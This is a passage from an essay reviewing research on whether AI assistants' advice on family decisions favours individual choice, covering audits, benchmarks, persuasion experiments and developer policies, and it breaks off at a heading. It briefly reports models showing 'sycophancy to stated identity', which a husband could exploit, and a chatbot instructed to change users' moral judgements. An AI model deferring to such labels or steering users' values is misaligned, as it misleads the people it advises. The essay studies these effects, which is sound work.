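The conversion to a five-point scale is wrong too. According to Jeripity Venkata, a score of exactly 5.00 means that a country's average lies at the end of the survey's answer scale. Mexico scores 5.00 on Q71, which would mean that every Mexican respondent had no confidence at all in the government. In the Mexican data from the World Values Survey (2024), 54 per cent gave that answer. The average was 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 4, which converts to about 4.1 (1 + 4 × 2.32/3). Japan scores 5.00 on Q45, but the Japanese data from the World Values Survey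 (2023) convert to about 4.6. On both items, the lowest of the ten countries scores exactly 1.00 and the highest exactly 5.00, which suggests that the conversion stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. If so, a country can score 1.00 or 5.00 even if it differs only slightly from the others, and subtracting its score from a judge's rating produces a meaningless number.

The audit therefore does not support the claims about Nigeria, India and Japan, or the overall gap of 0.76. The models may well stereotype the Japanese, who in other research score no higher than Americans on collectivism, but showing this would require a different benchmark. The survey has more suitable questions, including one on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which matches the dilemma of the eldest child almost exactly.

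The same mistake distorts the comparison between dilemmas, but adding the benchmark back to each reported gap corrects it. This recovers the judges' original scores, which are about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for challenging a manager. The models did give more individualist advice about marriage than about work. The score of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, although Jeripity Venkata also concluded that the models were unusually deferential to managers.

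### Country and language

Comparisons between models, or between versions of a dilemma, do not require the survey. Claude and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, and Gemini scored just over 0.4 points lower. The versions differed as follows.

| Version of the dilemma | Average score |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 4.23 |
| Local language, no country named | 3.94 |
| Local language, country named | 3.74 |
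| English, country named | 3.71 |

Naming a country in English lowered the score by about half a point, and switching to the local language lowered it by about 0.3 points. When the user named her country, the language made little difference on average, although Claude became slightly less individualist in the local language and Gemini slightly more.

The models' answers shifted most for India. The average score was 4.23 when the dilemmas were in English with no country given, 3.15 when they were in Hindi, and 3.05 when they were in English with "I am from India". For every other country, the average stayed at 3.5 or above however the user asked. The models therefore adapted to what they learned about a user, but they stayed on the individualist side for all users except Indians.

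An assistant's answers can change with the language for reasons unrelated to local values. The translations came from Google Translate, which may have made the Hindi more formal than the English. Safety training may also work unevenly across languages. In *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, Yu, Choi and Kim (2025) asked a model for unacceptable answers to sensitive questions in six languages, and it refused much more often in Hindi and Chinese than in Spanish or German.

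### How far to trust the scores

No human rated any of the 840 answers. The two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that they may share the leanings of the models they judged. *Jury Duty*, a 2026 study of AI judges rating images with American and Chinese prompts, also reports in its subtitle "calibration and orientation failures" when the material is culturally ambiguous.

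The judges knew each user's country and may have adjusted their scores to it. Nigeria provides a check on this because its "local language" was English, so its version with no country named had the same wording as the American one. The judges were told the countries were different but gave average scores of 4.17 and 4.23, so the country made little difference to their scores in that case.

The autonomy scores are harder to interpret. The judges had to score autonomy, authority and family separately, but their instructions defined only one scale, from collectivist to individualist. A score of 4.6 for autonomy may therefore be little more than a second rating of individualism. The average family score was 2.77, which Jeripity Venkata reads as playing down family duty. But on the scale the judges received, a score just below 3 would mean a slight lean towards the family.

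In nine of the ten dilemmas, relatives, neighbours or superiors are pressing the user to give something up, and several users say outright what they want. A model that always sided with the user would therefore look individualist. Researchers could test for this by having the other party ask for advice, such as the parents who write, "Our daughter wants to leave the degree we borrowed money for. What should we do?"

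This audit would have given high scores both to an assistant that sides with its user and to one that favours individual choice. The difference matters in the hospital case, where the son is the user but his mother's life is at stake. The first assistant would help him keep the secret, while the second would ask what his mother wants.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined the values that Anthropic's model Claude expresses in real conversations rather than invented dilemmas. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of the results, Claude emphasised personal autonomy and "individual enablement" in about 35 per cent of some 308,000 conversations. This figure reflects what people ask as well as the model's tendencies, since someone who wants help with her own plans will naturally get an answer about them.

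### Models from China

If the leaning came from Western developers, one would expect Chinese models to answer differently. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tested 17 models, including China's DeepSeek and Qwen, on 2,182 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma came with ten one-sentence answers, each written to fit the values of a different group of countries in GLOBE, a study of 62 societies. The answers did not name the cultures, and the model had to choose an answer and explain why.

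A model choosing at random would pick each group's answer 10 per cent of the time. All 17 models picked the Nordic answer most often, averaging 20.2 per cent overall and 23.9 per cent for dilemmas about the family. They picked answers from the Middle East and North Africa (5.8 per cent) and Eastern Europe (5.6 per cent) least often. DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of Anthropic's and Meta's models than to Qwen's, and Qwen's were closer to those of Google's and OpenAI's models.

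In these results, the models preferred some cultures' answers to others, but they did not simply prefer individualism. The answer written for English-speaking countries got 11.3 per cent, about the same as the one for sub-Saharan Africa (11.5 per cent). When the models explained their choices, they cited loyalty to family or group more often than any other value.

The preference may also arise partly because OpenAI's model o3, which wrote all the answers, made the Nordic ones more appealing. Rahman and Salam had reviewers check that each answer was reasonable for its culture, but did not ask people from those cultures to choose among the ten, so Nigerians or Egyptians might have picked the Nordic answer just as often. The test was also only in English, like most cultural datasets for language models, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*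 (2026).

### Autonomy against the patient's benefit

A medical audit bears more directly on paternalism. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, again including DeepSeek and Qwen, 208 invented cases of rare disease. Every case offered two medically defensible next steps, each serving a different one of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. When the patient's autonomy conflicted with her medical benefit, the models consistently favoured autonomy. But they did not put autonomy above everything. When one of the steps served justice, meaning a fair distribution of resources, they chose it 57 to 70 per cent of the time.

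Zhao and colleagues also report an "authority bias", in which a model's priorities depend on who is making the decision. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within a case. Almost all the cases about fair distribution involved committees, so the models may have chosen fairness over autonomy in committee cases because they favoured fairness anyway, not because they deferred to the committee's authority. The "individual" was also often a physician, surgeon or other specialist, so the finding doesn't show that models defer to patients. A better test would present one case several times and change only whether the patient, her son or her doctor decides.

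### Possible causes

Jeripity Venkata suggests several causes for the individualist advice. Models learn from English-language text, and published advice in English, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is heavily individualist. Companies then train models on people's ratings of answers, and many raters come from individualist, English-speaking societies. Users who like such advice may reinforce it with their own ratings. Anthropic also trains Claude on written principles, which Jeripity Venkata says encode individual autonomy. The audit tested none of these explanations.

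Claude and GPT-5.4 scored within 0.04 points of each other, so principles specific to Anthropic probably explain little of the leaning. The Chinese models' choices in CCD-Bench suggest that a developer's nationality matters less than what developers share, which could be training text, methods or both.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research in which standard methods of adjusting models to people's preferences reduced the range of values the models express, and other research in which raters from different cultures disagreed widely. Together these findings make it plausible that training on ratings favours some cultures' views over others, but they do not show that it pushes models towards individual choice.

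If AI assistants favour individual choice, ignorance of other cultures is a less likely cause than it once was. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict how acceptable people in different countries find behaviour such as divorce or drinking alcohol. Many older or smaller models did no better than chance or got the pattern backwards, while GPT-4o and some other recent models matched survey results much better. A model may therefore be able to predict that most people in a user's country disapprove of divorce and still tell her that she need not stay married.

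To separate the causes, researchers would have to test one model before and after each stage of its training. They could also train two copies on ratings from different countries, say Nigeria and the United States, and give both the same dilemmas.

### Effects on the people who ask

Advice that favours individual choice does not necessarily make users more individualist, since they can ignore it. Rahman and colleagues ran an experiment on this with 200 American adults. Participants advised strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether an 18-year-old should study law to please his stepfather or train for the career he wants. Before advising on one of the dilemmas, most participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

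Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their own values. People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, relative to values that concern other people, than those who had only read the list. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or between a third and a half of a standard deviation. After the next dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference had shrunk almost to zero.

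So even a conversation with no recommendation can briefly change what a person gives weight to, which could matter if she decides straight afterwards. But most of the change was in self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power, rather than in the wish to decide for oneself. All the participants lived in the United States, where the models' leanings are presumably most familiar.

Advice that takes a side may have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which people talked for five minutes to a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. Their judgements were still different two weeks later, while neutral conversations had no effect.

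The best evidence from outside the West concerns how people write. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write difficult emails to a boss, each in their own language. Without AI, the Japanese emails were more apologetic and indirect. Participants then received two AI drafts for further emails, one blunt and one deferential, which they could edit freely. On average, at least 85 per cent of the words in the emails they sent came from the draft.

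Japanese participants given the blunt draft used 3.7 fewer markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words than they had without AI, and Americans given the deferential draft used 4.9 more. Drafts in a group's usual style changed its writing much less, as one would expect of people who keep most of a draft. A Japanese assistant could therefore change American habits as easily as an American assistant could change Japanese ones.

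Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts to differ as much as possible, so everyday tools probably have smaller effects. When they asked models for drafts in Japanese, these were already more deferential than the English drafts. They also left out anyone who had declined to generate a draft, more than a third of the Americans but hardly any of the Japanese. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that Indians accepted 25 per cent of an AI's suggested phrases, compared with 19 per cent among Americans, and that the Indians' writing became more like Americans'.

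None of these experiments measured whether an assistant's advice changed who made a decision in a family. A woman in Lagos who asks about her unhappy marriage and reads that she is "not obligated to stay" may already have decided to leave. She may also dismiss the answer as foreign, or repeat it to her mother. To find out how often each happens, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants that give different advice, then ask them and their relatives months later what they did.

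## What an AI assistant's default should be

An AI assistant's default is how it answers when it has no information about how much authority the user expects individuals and their families to have. For example, a woman may ask whether to give up her job for her husband's family without mentioning how much say she thinks the family should have, and the assistant still has to answer. Audits suggest that current defaults favour individual choice, but this doesn't establish whether they should.

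### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company hopes for. The document says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Claude may voice concerns, but should respect users' right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". It should also care about their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

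That right covers only the user's own life. Askell and colleagues distinguish people whose instructions Claude should act on, such as users, from people whose interests it should only weigh. In the hospital case, the son is a user and his mother is one of the other people. On an ordinary reading, her diagnosis is outside his purview, but a familist could say that a mother's illness is the whole family's business. People who hold these two views could accept the same wording and still disagree about what Claude should do for him.

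OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It revised the document in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat a guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. The same reasoning counts against the son, who is sure that his mother would leave everything to him.

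For cultural differences, OpenAI added a default of following relevant social norms. Newsroom America also mentions professional norms, which can conflict with social norms in a hospital. Under family custom, the son may have to keep quiet, while the doctor's professional body tells the doctor to speak to the patient.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, describes a default as a "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a guess about family authority could aim at what most users want, what would be good for them or what is right, and these can differ.

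Both companies are American. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) asks whether a model trained on such a document reflects the culture of the people who wrote it. The paper tests Claude on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, asked both directly and as requests for advice. Evidence that Claude shares the writers' outlook would explain where its default came from but would not show that the default is bad.

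### One default for everyone

Supporters of a single autonomy-centred default can point out that the assistant hears only from the user. The newly married woman in the ten-country audit is asking about her own career, and the assistant cannot hear her husband's side.

A woman whose relatives want her to stop working has already heard their view. An assistant that matched its advice to the local average would repeat that view where families press hardest, and so give the least help to the women with the least power. She may have no one else to ask, because her friends know her husband and a lawyer costs money. Wrongly stressing family harmony also does more harm than wrongly stressing her right to decide. If she is happy to stop working, she can read that the decision is hers and still stop. If she wants to continue and reads only about keeping the peace, she may conclude that no decent person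 would refuse.

This default should protect the person whose life is at issue, who may not be the user. An autonomy-centred assistant would therefore decline to help the son mislead his mother and offer to help him find out what she wants to know.

Autonomy-centred advice can still do serious harm. A woman who defies her husband's parents may lose her home, while the company that built the assistant bears none of the consequences. Supporters can answer that she needs to know this risk in order to choose, so good advice includes what would probably happen to her if she refused, given where she lives. That answer is less helpful to a woman who believes that families should decide such things together and resents an assistant that assumes otherwise.

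### A default for each country or language

The best argument for local defaults is that a company in California has no standing to reform family life in Nigeria. Nigerians did not choose its managers and cannot remove them, and they will live with the results long after the company has moved on. OpenAI's reluctance to adjudicate morality also supports local defaults, since a policy of telling every daughter to follow her own wishes would take a side on a moral question. Fan wants to keep even doctors and the state from controlling a family's decisions, and would have less reason to let foreign software do so.

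Local defaults might also produce more useful advice. Advice written for a person who lives alone is of little use to someone who shares a house and an income with six relatives.

The developer then has to decide what the local norm is. In mainland China, most cancer patients want to know their diagnosis, but doctors usually speak to a relative first. A default based on what patients want would contradict one based on hospital practice. By choosing either, the developer would decide who speaks for China, and it has no more standing to do that than to reform Chinese families. Letting the government choose would not solve this, for the reasons Sen gave against officials who claimed to speak for Asian values.

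Language is an even rougher guide to a user's cultural norms than nationality. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. It may also come from a teenager in Chicago who speaks Spanish only with her grandmother.

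The argument about standing remains a good reason for restraint, but a company that has no standing to reform Nigerian families also has no standing to back the heads of those families against the other members.

### Following what the individual says

An assistant that goes by what each user says she expects does not need a general account of her country's norms. Suppose one woman writes that her mother's view comes first and that she wants it to, while her neighbour writes that she has decided to take a job abroad and needs help telling her parents. The assistant can give each woman advice that suits her. Beauchamp and many familists could both be content with the answer to the first woman, though they would disagree about whether she is delegating the decision to her mother, as Beauchamp would say.

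Under OpenAI's similar rule on objectivity, users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. By the same reasoning, an assistant should not infer from a user's surname that she wants to hear about obedience.

But this is a rule for replacing the default, and the default has to cover users who have said nothing. The assistant could begin by asking whether the user sees the decision as her own or her family's, but many people would find the question odd, and some would end the conversation.

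The assistant also needs to read users' statements carefully. A user who writes "I want to do what my family decides" is handing over a decision, but one who writes "My family expects me to obey" is only describing pressure. Users can hand over only their own decisions. If the son writes that his family never gives old people bad news, the assistant learns something about him but nothing about his mother's wishes. A husband also cannot hand over his wife's decisions by setting up a shared account and instructing the assistant to defer to him whenever she uses it.

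### Setting out several views

When it has no statement to go on, an assistant can explain several reasonable views and leave the choice to the user. For the newly married woman, it could describe why someone might put the two families' wishes first, why someone else might keep the career, and possible compromises such as part-time work or a trial year. This way, the developer does not have to rank moral traditions. The woman learns the reasons for her relatives' position rather than only feeling pressure from them, and she picks up arguments she can use when talking to her husband.

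She did ask what she *should* do, and a friend who always replied with a balanced survey of opinion would be exasperating. The assistant can give a recommendation if she asks for one. It should also skip the survey when someone is in danger. If a woman's husband beats her, the assistant should tell her where she would be safe rather than explain why some people value staying.

A list of options also steers the reader, because somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, in what order, and in what words. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even a conversation with a model instructed to recommend nothing briefly changed what people gave weight to.

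Familists may add that this default is still autonomy-centred, because it treats the user as the person who chooses, even between traditions. They are right about the procedure. Nash objected to asking patients whether they wanted a family decision, and he could object to a list of moral views for much the same reason. But leaving a decision to someone is different from advising her to put her own wishes first. After reading the options, the woman can do as her husband's parents ask, or take the list to a family meeting. Almost any answer to a person alone with her phone leaves her the decision in this minimal sense, even "do as your husband says", since she can ignore it. Setting out options therefore still assumes something about how she ought to live, but less than advice to follow her own wishes does.

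Even that minimal assumption fails when the decision belongs to someone else. If the assistant gave the son three thoughtful views on secrecy and left the choice to him, it would be treating the decision as his when his mother has never handed it over. It should first suggest ways to find out what she wants.

### Whether unwelcome advice imposes anything

Advice does not impose values on people merely by differing from the local average. This matters for a possible objection to an autonomy-centred default, that it imposes Western values. Imposing something on a person means making her bear it whether or not she agrees, as a government does with a tax. An aunt in Lagos who tells her niece to leave an unhappy marriage may hold an unusual opinion, but the niece can reject the advice and stay. If departing from the average were enough, every dissenter in Nigeria would be imposing on the neighbours.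 A gap between a model's advice and a country's survey answers is therefore not evidence of imposition, even if it is measured correctly.

However, an assistant talks to far more people than an aunt does. Suppose a million students ask whether to leave a degree their parents borrowed money to pay for, and the advice changes what 2 per cent of them do. If they ask a million different aunts, whose opinions divide evenly, the aunts persuade about 10,000 students to leave and 10,000 to stay, so the number who leave hardly changes. If they all ask one assistant that leans towards leaving, 20,000 more leave.

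The assistant has still not imposed anything on these students, since each of them could have ignored it. Their parents have to live with the results of advice they never saw, but they also have to live with the results of an aunt's advice. Unless the parents had a right to decide for their adult children, "influence" seems a better word than "imposition". Influence on this scale is worrying enough, because a few people at one company have pushed a very large number of families in the same direction.

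People find advice harder to ignore when they depend on the adviser. A user who consults an assistant about every quarrel may stop weighing what it tells her. When Sakai and colleagues gave employees email drafts and left them free to rewrite, the employees kept most of the words.

A user with no other adviser has nothing to compare the assistant's answers with, so she has a stronger claim to hear more than one view and to know that she can ask for a different approach. Her situation does not strengthen the case for giving her the average local view. She also loses the most if her only confidential adviser repeats what her relatives have told her.

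An assistant's default most clearly imposes a practice when an institution adopts the assistant and people cannot avoid it. For example, hospital software that sends every result straight to the patient's phone overrides the wishes of a woman who wanted her daughter to read the result first. Sending results to the eldest son instead would do the same to a woman who wanted to read them herself.

Local defaults can do something similar without anyone noticing. If an assistant leaves out an option because of a user's nationality, she can't accept or reject it as she could advice she has read, and she has no way of knowing that a woman in Leeds was told about it. The mother who thinks she has a harmless lump is in much the same position. Wherever the user lives, an assistant should therefore mention that refusing the family's wishes is an option. It should also present going along with them as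 a respectable choice, since leaving that out would narrow her view too. This favours setting out several views by default, then following what the user says about her own life.

### Facts and advice in different languages

None of the four answers gives a developer a reason to vary medical facts. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model's answers to medical questions should depend on the language of the question. The participants worked in medicine, anthropology or natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces language models. One position they could choose was that language should make no difference, because answers should rest only on current science. The other was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so answers should follow that culture's medical practices. The percentages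 below are averages of the three countries.

| Group | People | Language should make no difference | Answer should follow the culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropologists | 57 | 19% | 81% |
| NLP researchers | 121 | 61% | 39% |
| Medical professionals | 170 | 54% | 46% |

At least 75 per cent of the anthropologists in every country favoured adapting to the culture. Medical professionals differed more by country, with 57 per cent of the Americans but only 35 per cent of the Germans favouring this.

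Bui and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus for either position among NLP researchers or medical professionals. The NLP group did not differ significantly from an even split in any single country, but these national groups were small, with only 21 people in Spain. If 61 per cent of all 121 NLP researchers chose consistency, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so their preference is probably real but modest. Calling them researchers may also overstate their qualifications. Bui and colleagues recruited some participants through an online platform and checked their expertise by asking them to complete the title of a famous paper. Only three of the 47 Americans in the NLP group reported having a doctorate.

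The two options also combined several questions. A doctor who only wants patients to hear their own country's guidelines might choose adaptation without believing anything about language and identity. Guidelines do differ between countries. For example, American doctors find people at high risk of fractures from osteoporosis by combining a bone scan with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses more than fifty. The most common theme in the optional comments was that the medical content should stay the same but how it is communicated could change. Eight people objected that language and culture are not the same thing.

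Other studies that Bui and colleagues review show that some differences between answers are justified and others are not. Xu and Hu found that two models gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English, and underestimated how severe people's depression was. Respect for Chinese culture could not justify that, because a severely depressed person in Chengdu needs an accurate assessment as much as anyone. Dey and others studied a chatbot that advises Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. A standard test marked some of its answers wrong because the dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, or because the breastfeeding advice left out American federal law. Answers for Indian women should differ from those for Americans here, since Indian women buy different fish and live under different laws, but the difference should depend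 on where the user lives, not on whether she writes in Hindi or English.

The law on who hears a diagnosis is a local fact of this kind, so users in Taipei and Nanjing should get different answers about it. But who ought to decide is a separate question from what the law says, and the survey did not cover it. The anthropologists' preference for adaptation therefore does not show that they favor telling relatives first.

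An assistant that changes how it communicates can also end up withholding information. Gentle wording is as acceptable from an assistant as from a doctor, if the user can still learn the truth by asking. An assistant respects a user's choice when it leaves out survival figures she has said she would rather not see, but leaving them out because she writes in Korean takes that choice away from her.

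If the son asks whether his mother will do better never finding out, the assistant should give him the same account of the evidence in Chinese as in English, including the evidence on suicide. Its suggestions about how to learn what she wants can vary with the family. He might ask her over dinner, or he might get further by asking an aunt she confides in.

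## Designing assistants for different expectations

An assistant can fit its advice to a user only if it learns something about what she expects. A developer can let the model guess from her language or country, have it ask her, store her answers, leave the choice to a hospital, or change the model's training. Most published tests examine guessing, and their results give little reason to rely on it.

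### What people want from AI

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to ask people directly about their preferences. Each participant read about an imagined future system, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors wildlife. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected to it, and chose between an AI with autonomy and one with little.

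| Group | People | Control | Connection | Chose an AI with autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 127 | 4.21 | 2.61 | 28% |
| African American | 105 | 4.08 | 3.13 | 48% |
| Chinese | 116 | 3.72 | 3.81 | 76% |

The Chinese participants still thought control important, but less so than the European Americans did. In roughly 65 per cent of random pairs with one participant from each group, the European American would care more about control. The Chinese group was also younger, richer and 70 per cent male, but the differences in attitudes remained after adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Ge and colleagues did not ask about chatbots or family decisions, and a woman who wants to feel connected to an AI may not want it to side with her mother-in-law in a family decision.

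In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 3,500 people in ten countries hold short conversations with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. In six of the countries, they varied how humanlike the chatbot was. More humanlike versions raised reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan a version with a human name and humanlike pauses, but no extra warmth, lowered it. These national results are tentative, because only about 100 people per country used each version, but they don't suggest a single East Asian preference for companion-like AI. People in Japan and South Korea also found the chatbot about as humanlike as Americans and Germans did, and less humanlike than people in the other six countries did.

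Western countries differ from each other too. According to *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Americans supported moderating AI output for accuracy, safety and bias more strongly than Germans did.

For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 people's own descriptions of how AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the descriptions, and every other value in fewer than a quarter. Twelve per cent of participants wanted some customisation and 1 per cent rejected it, while 18 per cent objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence them. Only one person mentioned honouring elders. The participants were English-speaking online workers writing a few sentences each, so their not mentioning families does not show that they were indifferent to them. Many participants distinguished between what an AI should do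 by default and what it should do on request, and settings can preserve that distinction.

### Guessing from language, name or place

A model can infer a user's background without being told to. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect what the model has inferred about a user. When conversations with the model Gemma contained stereotypes about Asian people, the probe identified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent without them. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity. The researchers partly corrected this by shifting the model's internal activity towards the stated identity.

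Names and other hints have similar problems. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the apparent effect of a user's race depends on which cue reveals it and on the model. A developer who tests only surnames could therefore miss how the assistant responds when a user mentions a festival.

The language of a question also changes the advice, but not necessarily in the way speakers of that language would want. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgements varied with the language used and only partly matched human patterns.

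Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared two ways of using language as a cue. They gave eight models 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. In one version, the model read and answered a translation in one of 12 languages. In the other, it answered in English after being told to respond as a native speaker of that language. When the models had to choose a course of action, they recommended confronting the other person in 34.1 per cent of cases for the original English questions, 28.8 per cent when working in the other language, and 32.3 per cent when posing as a native speaker. Models posing as native speakers also gave less concrete advice and less help in planning what to do.

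A Korean user might get different advice depending on a technical choice she cannot see. Won and Hu did not ask Koreans which version they preferred, so nobody knows which one suits them better.

### Instructions that name a country

Developers can also put a line such as "The user is from Japan" in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tried this with eight models and six countries, using a questionnaire based on Hofstede's work. Seven models moved closer to the named country, but they had trouble matching Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) compares hand-written instructions of this kind with ones that software improves automatically. If the software's target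 is a country's survey average, however, a better instruction only brings the model closer to that average.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model background information about a person brings its answers closer to that person's. They gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent and other details of 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, then asked the models 55 of the survey's questions. For five of the seven models, these details raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own by 0.03 to 0.27.

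The models did this largely by answering like a typical member of the person's group. For 81 per cent of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, and point out that the rate would be about 50 per cent if the answers came from another member of the group picked at random.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Suppose answers within a group have a variance of 1. A model that knows only a person's group minimizes its average squared error, at 1, by always giving the group's average. It will then be closer to the average than almost everyone in the group. A model that copied a random member's answer would match the 50 per cent benchmark, but its average squared error would be 2. The result is therefore better evidence that a demographic profile predicts one person's answers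 poorly than that the models are prejudiced.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the models a chat about careers or investments instead of the profile, and the answers moved away from group averages. But GPT-5.1's answers then had a correlation of only 0.54 or 0.57 with the person's own, compared with 0.58 when it had no information about the person. An AI had written these chats from the demographic profiles, so they may have contained little about what the person believed.

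Another method is to adjust a model's internal activity directly. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, did this along the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey, which run roughly from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Pushing a model along one dimension also moved it along the other, much as the two are correlated in human answers. This method would not suit an atheist who wants her parents to have a say in her marriage, because making the advice give them more weight might also make it more religious.

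Assistants can also fail by deferring to whatever identity a user states. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata calls it "sycophancy to stated identity" when models become less individualist after someone adds the name of a country. Some adaptation is reasonable, but it becomes sycophancy when the label outweighs what the user has said she wants. A husband can also exploit this tendency by saying his family is traditional before asking how to make his wife give up her job.

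### Asking the user and storing her answer

An assistant can avoid most of the guesswork about a user's expectations by asking a short question, as a doctor can ask a patient before a biopsy. If someone asks about moving abroad, it might write, "Would you like to think this through as your own decision, or as one you'll make with your family?" It should ask only when the answer would change its advice, and let the user skip the question.

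There seem to be no published tests of whether such a question improves advice about family decisions. It could fail if people in a hurry pick the first option, or if people under pressure give the answer their relatives expect. Someone who has never thought of the decision as hers may also not understand the choice. The assistant can reduce this last problem by giving its first advice on either basis and asking which part was useful.

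A stored profile saves the user from answering the same questions again. The best entries would be narrow and in her own words, such as "talk to me directly about my health", "include my daughter in big decisions" and "no survival figures unless I ask". A broad label such as "traditional" would bring back stereotypes. Each entry should cover only her own decisions, and she should be able to read, change and delete it.

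The same setting may have different effects in different models. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested instructions to value or reject 32 principles, ranging from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". Phi-4 and Claude-4 changed little, while Grok-4, Gemini-2.5 and others changed a great deal and could even shift against benevolence. A setting that gives parents slightly more weight could therefore do almost nothing in one model and produce lectures on obedience in another. A developer who changes the underlying model needs to test the settings again.

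Memory can also strengthen a group stereotype. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's answers for 81 per cent of people were closer to their group's typical answers than the people's own answers were. This rose to 93 per cent when the model received notes about values alongside a demographic profile. The notes came from survey data that vary between demographic groups, so notes in a user's own words might work better.

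### Training on preferences from many countries

A developer can collect ratings from many countries and train a model on them, instead of adapting the assistant to each user. In the usual method, people compare two answers, and a reward model learns to give a higher score to the one they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well.

Recruiting more varied raters is not enough to produce a model that can serve different people. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer advice to consult the family first (A) and 40 per cent prefer advice to decide alone (B). A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the reward model's scores for A and B. To match the ratings, the model has to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An assistant trained only to maximize the score will give everyone A, including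 the 40 per cent who wanted B. Adding enough raters who prefer B could reverse the result, but everyone would still get the same advice.

It would be better to tag each comparison with the rater's own answer about who should decide than with the rater's country. The model could then learn what people with that expectation find helpful, wherever they live, whereas tagging by country would replace a global average with national ones.

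Users also do not reliably give higher ratings to more accurate answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the project that had collected the 1,500 descriptions. Nine of the 12 AI answers that made factual claims contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Experts therefore need to check medical facts, whatever people prefer.

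Researchers are also training steerable pluralistic models, which can take on a particular perspective when asked. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several methods and got the best results from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its answer matches a known correct one, in this case the answer that fits the requested perspective. This kind of training teaches a model to follow a user's stated wish to involve her family, but someone still has to find out what she wants if she hasn't said.

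### Laying out several value frames

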